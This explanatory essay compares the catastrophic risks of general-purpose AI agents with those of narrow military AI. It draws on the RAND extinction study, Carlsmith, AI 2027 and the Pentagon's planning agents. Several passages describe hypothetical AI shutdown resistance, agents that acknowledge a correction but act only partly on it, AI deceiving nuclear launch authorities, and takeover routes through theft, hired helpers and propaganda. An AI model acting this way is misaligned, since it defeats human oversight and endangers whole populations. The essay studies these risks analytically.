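# Catastrophic risks that general-purpose AI agents would add to military AI

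## Narrow military AI, general-purpose agents and how to compare their risks

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for tasks that would otherwise need human perception or judgement, such as finding vehicles in aerial video, scheduling transport or aiming interceptors at incoming missiles. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a Harvard study group, traces its history back to the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which the US military developed in the late 1980s to plan the movement of people and supplies. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used neural networks to recognise and classify possible targets in surveillance data. Each of these systems handled one kind of task.

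The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini differ in kind from narrow military AI. Their developers train them on enormous bodies of text and other data, and customers then adapt them to uses that nobody specified in advance. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and organisations, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. Some armed forces now connect agents made from such models to military software. Many people fear that this could end in catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a nuclear war, mass death across countries or a lasting loss of human control. But armed forces could bring about a nuclear war without any AI, or with quite simple automation, so it is hard to tell how much of the danger comes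 from the agents being general-purpose.

### One strait, defended twice

Suppose a navy has orders to keep a strait open to merchant ships while a hostile neighbour threatens them from the shore with missiles, drones and mines. In one version of the defence, the navy uses three separate AI systems. The detection system uses radar returns and camera images to give each contact a label, such as tanker, fishing boat, drone or missile, and a confidence score. The routing system computes a course for each convoy from the positions of known hazards. The interception system uses an incoming missile's track to work out which ship can reach it, then fires within limits that officers set beforehand. Human officers do everything in between, including deciding whether an odd cluster of fishing boats matters, whether to hold a convoy back, and whether to ask the government for permission to strike a launcher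 ashore.

Each of the three systems is a narrow component: an AI system for one bounded task, with no goals beyond it.

In the other version, the commander uses a general-purpose agent, an AI system that takes a goal in ordinary language, plans its own steps across many kinds of task and acts through tools. The commander tells it to keep the strait open to merchant shipping for thirty days with as few losses as possible. The agent has the same ships, sensors and interceptors, and can call the same three components as tools. It breaks the goal into steps that cover most of what the staff used to do. It reads intelligence reports, writes the convoy timetable, drafts a warning to the neighbour's coast guard, writes code to merge two radar feeds and picks which launchers to watch. When a mine damages a tanker, it changes the plan without waiting for an officer to divide the problem up again.

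These definitions depend on what the system has to do, so a large language model can fall under either one. A model that only translates intercepted radio traffic is a narrow component, however much it has learned about the world. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler uses translation to make the same point. The task ends once the system has translated the text, and knowledge of history or chemistry would improve the translation without giving the system any wider aim.

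Real systems will often fall between narrow military AI and general-purpose agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that the AI ethicists Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to definitions that treat generality as all-or-nothing. They proposed five levels based on how many tasks an agent has mastered, with the top level covering the whole range of human cognitive work. The agent in the strait could be far below the top level and still have enough breadth to do the staff's connecting work.

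The important change is that the agent does this connecting work. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that the features that make language-model agents attractive to armed forces, such as initiative and interpretation, also displace human judgement, which makes their ethical use in lethal settings unattainable for the foreseeable future. That argument is about whether a human exercises proper judgement over killing, and an agent could repeatedly violate that standard without coming near a nuclear war. The point about displaced judgement still applies to the strait scenario, because the agent replaces the human staff who handle every output of one machine before it becomes the input of the next.

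### Holding the weapons fixed

Added risk is the risk with the general-purpose agent minus the risk with narrow components and their staff carrying out the same mission with the same weapons and rules. Replacing the agent with those components and staff will eliminate some routes to catastrophe, because no narrow component can take the first step along them. It will only reduce the risk from others, and may leave a few unchanged.

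Weapons access, meaning how far an AI system's output can lead to the use of force without a further human decision, also has to stay the same. If an officer must approve every strike ashore in the first version, an officer must approve every one in the second. Otherwise, the danger that comes from removing the officer would look like an effect of generality.

The difference can be written as a formula:

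added risk = d × (f_g × c_g − f_n × c_n)

Here d is the chance that the navy deploys the agent over some period, such as a year, f is the chance of a serious failure in that period, and c is the chance that such a failure becomes a catastrophe. The subscripts g and n mark the general agent and the narrow components. If the navy might deploy the agent and otherwise keeps its narrow components, the total risk is d × f_g × c_g + (1 − d) × f_n × c_n. If it rules the agent out, the risk is f_n × c_n. Subtracting the second risk from the first gives the formula.

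The numbers here are invented to illustrate the formula, and nobody has measured any of them for a real military system. Let d = 0.5, f_g = 0.02, c_g = 0.05, f_n = 0.03 and c_n = 0.01. The agent's risk is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, and the narrow components' risk is 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003. Multiplying the difference, 0.0007, by d gives 0.00035, or about one in 2,900. In this example the narrow components fail 1.5 times as often as the agent, but their risk is less than a third of the agent's because their failures grow less often.

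The agent can also reduce risk. With these failure rates, it adds risk only if its failures are more than 1.5 times as likely as the narrow system's to become catastrophes. At c_g = 0.015 the added risk is zero, and at c_g = 0.01 it is −0.00005, so the navy is safer with the agent. Neither an agent's low error rate nor one spectacular failure is enough to show whether it adds risk, because that depends on both how often each system fails and how likely its failures are to become catastrophes.

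The quantities f and c are chances of rare events, so a few years without disaster provide little evidence about either. The comparison deliberately holds the mission fixed, to separate the danger of the agent itself from the danger of giving it a bigger job. But a navy that buys an agent will probably ask more of it than it asked of the old components, since that is much of the reason to buy one, so the comparison may understate the effects of adopting agents in practice.

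### Two failures without general agents

The narrow side of the subtraction is not zero, and history offers some idea of what it contains.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow received a satellite alarm that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. The system then reported four more. Relations were very bad, as Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm to his superiors. He reasoned that a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. Ground radars then detected no missiles. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov's report would have gone through several officers and the Soviet leadership before any launch, so nobody can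 say what would have happened if he had called the attack real.

The second history concerns Patriot, an air-defence system that tracks and classifies objects largely by itself. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. A British inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad, that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and that the battery's crew had about a minute to act. Ten days later Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The US Defense Science Board, an advisory panel to the Pentagon, afterwards criticised the largely automatic way Patriot was operated and the training that had taught crews to trust its software.

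In terms of the formula, the Patriot failures were frequent but small. They killed three people on their own side, and nothing escalated. The satellite failure harmed no one, but the system was so closely tied to nuclear weapons that a failure was far more likely to lead to catastrophe than one in Iraq. Both systems were narrow, so a false warning can lead to nuclear war without any general-purpose AI, and replacing an agent with narrow components would not remove that risk.

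Both failures were also confined to the system's own task. The satellite system could only raise an alarm, and the Patriot battery could not go on to reroute other aircraft or strike the airfield from which the supposed missile had come. A general-purpose agent could carry one error through several kinds of task without a person handling it in between, which is the main reason to suspect that c_g exceeds c_n.

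The same histories also support the other side of the argument, that generality could well lower f while it raises c. Petrov was right because he used knowledge from outside the warning task, namely what a first strike would look like. An agent with access to the ground radars might have made the same inference, and one that knew the flight schedule in Kuwait might not have shot down the Tornado.

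### What an agent might add

The added risk could come from four main sources. One is campaign planning, which means arranging many operations over weeks or months to achieve one military aim. Over thirty days in the strait, an agent might send decoy convoys to use up the neighbour's missiles before moving the real tankers. Human staffs already plan campaigns, but they work slowly and include many people who can object. How long a plan an agent can manage is partly an empirical question. Researchers track it with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

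Cross-domain strategy combines land, sea, air, space, cyber, nuclear and diplomatic moves in one plan. The agent might pair a convoy with a cyber operation that disables the coastal radars. If the neighbour also relies on those radars to warn of a nuclear attack, a plan that made sense as a naval move could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. None of the narrow components could have combined the two moves, though a careless human staff could have.

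Shutdown resistance occurs when an agent continues, delays or interferes after an authorised person tells it to stop. Researchers have looked for this behaviour in laboratory experiments. An interception system may fail to stop because its switch is faulty, but it has no month-long goal that stopping would frustrate.

The last candidate is misalignment, an AI system pursuing aims its developers or users did not intend. Armies have long dealt with a human version of this problem through commander's intent, the purpose behind an order, which subordinates should serve when events depart from the plan. An agent told to keep losses as low as possible could keep every tanker in port, or propose destroying every launcher on the coast before any of them fires, though the commander meant neither. The most extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining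 it is extremely difficult or impossible. AI systems would need further capabilities to cause human extinction.

Boulanin (2025), in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, a note for an international commission on military AI, compares accidents that existing military AI can already cause with those that generative AI could add. Existing systems can mistake a civilian bus for a military vehicle, or an officer can send them into conditions they were not designed for. Boulanin warns that models that turn spoken orders into plans may also misread an order and, for example, take a weapon into enemy territory it was not supposed to enter, and that a more adaptive weapon may form subgoals at odds with the commander's intentions. He infers these added risks from the known weaknesses of the technology and reports no cases of them in the field.

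### Six failures and a claim about novelty

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) has the most explicit list of what is new about agents. It links six failures of control to six of their capabilities, and rates how far older automation had anything similar.

| Failure | What happens | Analogue in older automation, according to Sahoo |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent's reading of an order drifts from what the operator meant | None |
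| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction formally and replans so that little changes | None |
| Belief resistance | The agent's own picture of the situation outweighs the operator's judgement | None |
| Commitment irreversibility | Many small, authorised actions add up to something nobody can undo | Limited |
| State divergence | Over a long operation the operator loses track of what the agent is doing | Partial |
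| Cascade severance | Agents react defensively to one another until the operator loses the group | None |

Sahoo writes in his introduction as if all six had no analogue. He argues that a drone that follows waypoints cannot misinterpret an instruction, and that a conventional sensor network cannot resist an operator's assessment. In his table, he more carefully limits the claim to four.

Sahoo illustrates the failures with eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing. Twenty-three minutes in, an adversary feeds them false data about a valuable target, and three of the agents accept it. Five minutes later the commander tells them to disregard the target. Two comply, but the third acknowledges the order and moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. Sahoo measures this by dividing the change in behaviour that a correction produces by the change the operator intended. Full obedience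 scores 1, and this agent scores 0.4, below the 0.6 that he would require for a correction of moderate size. The commander then resets part of the agent's picture of the world, and control recovers. The scenario is hypothetical, so it shows what correction absorption would look like but not how often it happens. Sahoo also says that his metrics still need calibration against real agents.

Older cases already cast some doubt on the claim that these risks are new. The Patriot software applied its criteria as programmed, yet the system shot down a Tornado that no commander wanted to hit, so a machine's actions could already depart from the purpose of its instructions. With an agent, that gap can open in a different place each time, because the agent interprets the same instruction anew in each context and an enemy can plant material that changes the interpretation. Belief resistance also has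 a partial precedent. The Patriot did not resist its crew, but the crew trusted its classification, with the same result for the Tornado. Cascades have happened before too. In May 2010, automated trading programs reacting to one another helped to drive a sudden fall in American share prices, though they held no beliefs about one another.

Correction absorption holds up best under this check. A narrow component either takes a new setting or fails to take it. To accept an order and then plan around it, a system needs the ability to replan and a goal that persists after the order, and the three components in the strait have neither.

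### The narrow alternative

If generality does add risk, an armed force could in principle decline it. Two proposals from outside the military world show how.

Drexler's account is the older. He describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does a bounded task, and he treats agency as optional. In his account, broad ability comes from combining specialised services, some of which coordinate the others, and no single system needs a goal about the state of the world. He also argues that competition will tend to keep the parts narrow, because a component that uses resources on anything outside its task will lose to a more efficient rival.

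The obvious military objection to human choice is speed, since a navy that waits for humans to choose may lose to one that lets its agent choose. Drexler accepts this for tactics. Missile defence has to run at machine speed, and he expects planners to hand over such decisions. But he argues that in strategy, quality matters more than speed. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a commander can pick among them, quickly if need be. People can also approve a strategy in advance that includes a fast response. His example is American nuclear planning, which took decades to work out and provides for immediate retaliation.

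The 1983 Petrov incident is a problem for this argument. Petrov had to make a decision with strategic stakes in the time usually available for a tactical one. A response approved in advance did not help him, because he had to judge whether the condition for it had been met. Drexler may be right that surprises requiring very fast and large strategic rethinking will be rare, but one could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

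Bounded services reduce the risks of shutdown resistance and misalignment much more than the risk of bad strategy. Suppose the navy in the strait example buys a service that proposes complete thirty-day campaigns and leaves the choice to the commander. The service has no standing goal and cannot resist shutdown in any meaningful way, but it can still propose the cyber operation that blinds the wrong radar, and a tired commander can still approve it. Drexler writes that bounded services bring "ample risks", including more power for bad actors, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in systems of services need further study.

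Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) describes artificial general intelligence as combining three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Systems strong in only one, such as a bot that bids in auctions, worry him least. He thinks systems that combine two require major efforts to manage. He wants governments to prevent the combination of all three at or above the level of top human experts, and to encourage "Tool AI" instead, including composite systems whose parts people can monitor and understand.

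Aguirre's scheme places some existing weapons outside its safest category. An interception system that fires by itself and outperforms any human gunner is already autonomous and highly competent, and lacks only generality. He also concedes that an expert virology system should be regulated more strictly even if it were narrow and passive, so risk depends on what a system can affect as well as how general it is.

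Aguirre also asks for evidence that would supply values for the formula. Where an AI system acts autonomously, he wants a guarantee in the form of a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that number, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. Nobody yet has a number for f_g or c_g, or a reason to believe one.

He also doubts that the line between tool and agent will hold by itself. Pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. In the strait, the planning service could become an agent without any new technology. The navy could buy it, find its proposals good, and after some months let it send the routine ones straight to the ships.

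## What an AI system would need to cause human extinction: the RAND study

An agent that sends routine orders to a navy's ships is far from able to kill everybody. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by RAND, an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, tries to work out what an AI system would need to do that. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, doubted that AI could end the species. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they looked for a scenario that would disprove it.

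The team asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, because they thought that the species could eventually recover from a few thousand survivors. They worked out how far an AI system could push each of three threats that people often call existential (nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change). The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a news article that quotes the report at length, calls the study a wargame, but it was an analysis on paper with no players.

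*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) objects that three unconvincing scenarios cannot confirm the hypothesis, since a future AI system would not be limited to those three methods and a single convincing scenario would refute it. This is correct as far as the headline conclusion goes. It is a weaker objection to the team's list of required capabilities, because a fourth method of killing everyone would presumably also need a way to affect the physical world and a way to avoid being stopped.

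### What stops each scenario

For nuclear war, the team assumed the AI system controlled all of the roughly 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. People are too numerous and too scattered for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The fires would also produce too little smoke to cause extinction. Even if the AI system targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

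In the nuclear scenario, the size of the arsenal and the spread of the population prevent extinction. Neither is a limit on the AI system, so the finding does not rule out a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions. The report also considers three ways AI might cause such a war. A government could put models into the chain of decision. An AI system could deceive the people with authority to launch, by shaping their beliefs about an enemy or by faking technical data. It could also take control without permission, most likely through computer networks. The Existential Risk Observatory points out that the RAND team regarded deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, and called them non-existential only because it judged that one nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

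Vermeer's team took pathogens more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. If 5,000 people are enough to restart the species, an attack would have to leave fewer than one survivor in 1.6 million. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to total lethality, and that AI could help to spread them quickly around the world. But some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and an AI system would have to hunt them down while the people who run its power stations and data centres were dying. The report concludes that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down before it could finish. The team could neither establish that this scenario was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

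A separate scholarly review, *Extinction of the human species*, sets similar conditions. A catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, leave the survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and defeat humanity's ability to learn about the threat and respond.

Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction because people could move towards the poles. But industry can produce greenhouse gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide, some of which persist for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic humans make each year, would leave nowhere habitable. The main obstacle is that other people could stop the effort, so an AI system would have to organise chemical production on that scale and hide it from international monitoring for as long as it took.

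This scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. The report calls it a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but also says it is unclear what AI would contribute, since a human conspiracy with enough factories could do the same thing.

According to the report, an attacker might combine methods. A pathogen would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the places where people survived, and a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Vermeer still concludes that none of these methods could cause extinction by accident.

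### Four capabilities, sorted

The team identified four things that an AI system would need in order to cause extinction, and concluded that it would fail if it lacked any one of them. The sorting below, by type of AI and by whether armed forces would provide each thing, applies this report's definitions and is not in the study.

| Capability | Could a narrow component have it? | Could a general-purpose agent have it? | Would military deployment supply it? |
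|---|---|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No, though a person could use the component for that end | Yes, from a user's instruction or through misalignment | No |
| Control of key physical systems | Yes, but only of the system it was built to run | Yes, across many systems | Largely, for weapons; not for chemical plants |
| Ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | In part, for one task such as faking a radar signal | Yes, over a long period and with many people | In part, because secrecy hides programmes from outsiders |
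| Ability to keep operating without human maintainers | No | Only with robots, power and factories to direct | In part, through hardened sites and unmanned vehicles |

Of the four capabilities, generality matters most for the objective of causing human extinction. An interception system cannot develop that objective. A general-purpose agent could adopt it because someone, such as a terrorist, asked it to. It could also acquire the objective unintentionally, and Vermeer writes that somebody could plausibly build a system with all four capabilities by accident. He notes that developers have already observed AI with the capacity for scheming and deception. Military deployment would do little to give an agent this objective, because a state wants its own people to live and no sensible order would include extinction.

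A narrow AI component can already exert physical control by firing a missile or opening a valve. A general agent's advantage is that it can operate many systems together toward one aim. Armed forces are the most obvious source of such systems, but civilian robots could be another. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND follow-up, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if millions of civilian robots came to carry AI as capable as a person at intellectual tasks. They argue that general-purpose robots are more dangerous than specialised ones, because a hijacker can do far more with a humanoid robot than with a vacuum cleaner. They suggest, among other things, a rule that robot controllers use only narrow AI, even if a more general system designed that AI.

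They would also ban the production and sale of armed, generally capable robots for all civilian uses, "even if they are allowed for military use cases". If governments followed this advice, armies would be the only lawful owners of such robots. The paper does not assess this military exception, because enemy states' use of such robots in warfare is outside its scope.

A narrow image generator could produce a false satellite picture, which is all that the report's "hard" disinformation route requires. Hiding a chemical programme for years would take a different kind of deception, because the system would have to keep its story consistent as inspectors, suppliers and workers asked new questions. Military secrecy would make this easier by reducing the number of people who can ask, but it would also put the agent among security officers whose job is to be suspicious.

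The last requirement, surviving without human maintainers, is the hardest for any present system to meet, but it may not be necessary in every scenario. The report's list of minimum capabilities for the climate scenario contains large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the objective of causing extinction, but not survival. Gases that persist for centuries would keep warming the planet after the AI system stopped running. Vermeer argues that survival is still required because the system would need to take further action once society had begun to collapse. That argument applies more clearly to a pandemic that leaves survivors in remote areas than to a planet that has become uninhabitable.

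### Lowering the bar to catastrophe

A war that left a few thousand survivors would still be a catastrophe, and an AI system could cause a catastrophe without meeting many of the requirements for extinction.

An AI system could help cause a nuclear war without being able to outlive its makers, because the missiles would strike within hours. It would not need a goal of killing people, since a false alarm or a misread manoeuvre could be enough. It also would not need to deceive anyone if a government had put it in the decision chain and the people there believed its output. It would only need some influence over the decision to launch or over the information behind it. A narrow component can have that influence, as the Soviet satellite system did in 1983.

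Narrow AI could also make nuclear war more likely even if no one connects it to a launch system. RAND (2018) considered AI that performs the bounded task of locating and targeting an enemy's nuclear launchers. A country that thinks its missiles have become easy to find may fear losing them in a first strike, and could disperse them, build more or fire early. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke describe six ways in which AI in, around or directed against nuclear command systems could raise the chance of escalation. Several nuclear powers have pledged to keep launch decisions in human hands, but these pledges do not address a rival's fear of losing its launchers.

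The requirements for causing extinction point mostly to a general agent, but narrow components can meet those that remain for causing nuclear war. Counting nuclear war as well as extinction therefore makes the total risk larger and the share added by general agents smaller, though the amount they add may well be larger too. The remedies that Vermeer favours, such as fewer nuclear weapons and better pandemic surveillance, would help against both kinds of AI because they reduce the harm after a failure, which lowers both c_g and c_n in the earlier formula.

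A pathogen attack that causes a catastrophe short of extinction would not have to reach isolated communities, which removes most of the need for robots and self-maintaining infrastructure. Someone would still have to intend to make a weapon, but that could be a human. According to the RAND report, a variety of human actors could plausibly carry out an attack with a novel pathogen in the future.

Loss of control removes the survival requirement in another way, because people under an AI system's control can keep running its power stations, for wages or out of fear. The Existential Risk Observatory considers this the main flaw in RAND's approach. It argues that conquerors rarely kill everyone, and that an AI system that had secured control could then cause extinction whenever and however it chose.

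Some definitions set the bar much lower still. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), one study counted as catastrophic any outcome with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on a civilisational scale. The experts it consulted gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of such an outcome within five years, and put cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm at 21%. Vermeer reports that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%. Both sets of estimates could be right, because a bad enough cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anybody. An estimate of the chance of "AI catastrophe" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which outcomes it includes.

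### Whether a misaligned agent needs an army

If armed forces are best at supplying physical control, then keeping general agents away from weapons looks like an important safeguard. Some people argue that it would make little difference, because a sufficiently capable misaligned agent could gain power through computers and people without being given an army.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the best-known version of the underlying argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a system whose goals are slightly wrong has a reason to seek them and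 to stop people from correcting it.

Carlsmith divides the path to disaster by 2070 into six steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
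4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Military deployment could make the fourth and fifth steps more likely, but the argument does not depend on it.

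The Existential Risk Observatory describes how an unarmed agent might take over. The agent could break into banks or cryptocurrency exchanges, hire people with the stolen money, and use social and traditional media to manipulate beliefs until few people wanted to resist. To argue that a takeover requires little killing, the group cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The Netherlands surrendered after about 1,150 people died, roughly 0.01% of its population of nine million.

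The example better supports the other side of the dispute. The Dutch surrendered because a German army had already invaded and plainly could do to other cities what it had done to Rotterdam. Few deaths were needed because so much force backed the threat. An agent with money and a talent for propaganda would still have to turn them into a means of coercion that people could not resist, and governments have police and armies to resist it.

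An AI agent might cause a catastrophe using only civilian machines. Vermeer and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach in which hijacked drones and vehicles carry explosives to fuel tanks while other vehicles block the roads. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of American container shipping, so the attack would meet some definitions of catastrophe. It would require many more robots than exist today and an agent able to hijack them en masse. Vermeer and colleagues note that experts disagree about when AI that capable will arrive.

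Another RAND project examined how a government might respond to an attack by unarmed agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise, each with 10 to 16 people playing senior American officials. The players first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Many thought that by then an effective response might be almost impossible. The designers assumed the agents would succeed in spreading, so the exercise is evidence about the government's preparedness, not about what agents can do.

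The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI system. If officials guessed wrong, they could retaliate against a nuclear power for something it had not done. This result bears on the dispute because an agent without access to weapons could cause a catastrophe this way, by provoking people who have them.

The opposing view is that military deployment would let less capable agents take over and would remove most of the warning. *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is the most widely read illustration of this view. In the darker of its two endings, the United States and China race to build weapons and robots under the direction of superhuman AI systems because each government fears falling behind. The two sides' AI systems are misaligned and collude with each other. A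 peace deal then puts a jointly built AI system in charge, and in 2030 that system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

The military build-up in the story supplies what Vermeer's team found hardest in the RAND study. Robot factories let the AI system operate without human maintainers, and drones reach the isolated communities. People allow the build-up because they fear the rival. But the story is weak evidence that weapons lower the capability an agent needs, because its AI systems are already superhuman at persuasion and research before they have an army. The build-up makes their victory quicker and more complete. A test of the claim would need a much less capable agent that succeeded only because of its weapons.

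The point about warning is stronger. An unarmed agent has to steal money, recruit helpers and acquire machines, and a bank or police force might notice at each stage. If an agent already directs weapons, the first visible sign of trouble could be an attack. However, armed forces keep logs, isolate networks and can require a second person's approval, while a commercial agent with open internet access may face fewer checks. The decision to deploy also gives officials a chance to refuse before anything has gone wrong, though *AI 2027* assumes that rivalry makes them unwilling to do so.

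Much of the disagreement is about timing. Both sides can accept that an armed agent needs less capability to take power than an unarmed one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unarmed agent would have to complete a year of skilled work without help, an armed one would have to complete only a month, and the length of task that AI can complete alone doubles every six months. Going from a month to a year takes log₂(12), or about 3.6, doublings, which is about 21.5 months. During that period, a takeover would be possible only with access to weapons. People who expect AI to close this gap quickly have reason to worry more about alignment than about weapons, and people who expect it to take decades have reason to worry more about weapons.

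For catastrophes short of a takeover, the timing matters less and weapons matter more. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that an ordinary malfunction, and not only misalignment, could trigger a loss of control. Such a failure would be much more dangerous in an agent with authority to fire weapons than in one that browses the web. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) distinguishes people who see AI as a powerful but normal technology from people who expect it to become an autonomous power. Carlsmith's argument depends on something like the second view, but a faulty agent with weapons is dangerous whichever view is right.

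Stix and colleagues recommend that developers and governments concentrate on where an AI system is deployed, what it can affect and what it has permission to do, because its capabilities and tendencies are still poorly understood. In military use, which they list among the high-stakes settings, a commander can decide whether an agent has access to a missile launcher even though the commander cannot yet verify the agent's goals.

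## Planning long campaigns: the Pentagon's planning agents

The Pentagon's planning agents produce plans and target options, and officers decide which ones to carry out. The agents do not control any missile launcher, so any risk they add has to come through the officers' decisions. Over a campaign of several weeks, though, officers may make hundreds of these decisions, each from a list that an agent has drawn up.

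### From a commander's question to a set of options

The main project is Agent Network, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth started with a memorandum on 9 January 2026. In the memorandum, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, gave the project a scope "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of finding a target, striking it and checking the result. Hegseth wanted a first demonstration within six months.

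The same project drew attention in late June 2026 for offering commanders target options "within seconds". According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options. The department is developing the project with its commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The contractors are Palantir, whose software underlies the current version of Maven, and Lumbra, a newer firm that makes software for coordinating agents. The department promises rigorous testing as it builds and fields the system, but released no test results at the launch.

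Thunderforge is older and more directly about campaigns. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for it. Scale supplies the agents, and DefenseScoop (2025) lists Microsoft's language models and Lattice, a software platform from the weapons company Anduril, as other components. The unit told Defense One (2025) that the Pacific and European commands would use Thunderforge for "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment".

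The Pentagon has not published a full account of how either system works. Taken together, the public descriptions suggest a process like this:

1. A commander asks a question, such as how to keep a strait open for a month. Staff officers load the commander's intent, the rules on using force, and data on the available ships, aircraft and weapons.
2. A language model splits the question into smaller ones, and agents search databases and intelligence feeds for answers.
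3. Agents draft several courses of action, the military term for complete ways of carrying out a mission. Each gives forces, routes, timings and risks.
4. Other agents criticise each draft from the standpoint of one domain, such as air or cyber, and a simulation plays the draft against a model enemy.
5. The system revises the drafts and shows the commander a short list.
6. The commander picks an option, changes it or rejects them all. Agents can then draft the detailed orders, which a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center expects would save hundreds of hours of staff work in each planning cycle.

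Much of this was still only planned when journalists last described it. IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* reported that the Pacific command had tried parts of the system in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, and that connections to internal databases and military simulations would come later.

The department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That is true of the sixth step, where the commander chooses, but by the end of the fifth step software has already discarded most of the possible targets and plans, and the commander may never learn what they were.

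Scale AI promises "decision advantage at every echelon of command" in one publication, but no test supports this sales claim. In another, on wargaming, it acknowledges that pilot projects have produced too little comparative evidence to guide what the armed forces buy. In *All Players*, a 2026 request for simulation tools, the Defense Innovation Unit says the department cannot rehearse and validate its war plans at the scale and speed it needs. If that is so for plans that people write, the department will struggle to check an agent's month-long plan before using it in a war.

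Keeping track of the agents is also difficult. A Pentagon intelligence security official quoted in Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) described great enthusiasm for letting people build their own agents, but thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

### What the Air Force tested

The best public evidence on machine planning comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams spend about two weeks building tools alongside military crews, and evaluators compare the tools' plans with the crews' own.

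In the second experiment, in 2025, the task was to match weapons to targets. Human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude gave those figures in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He added that some of the AI plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

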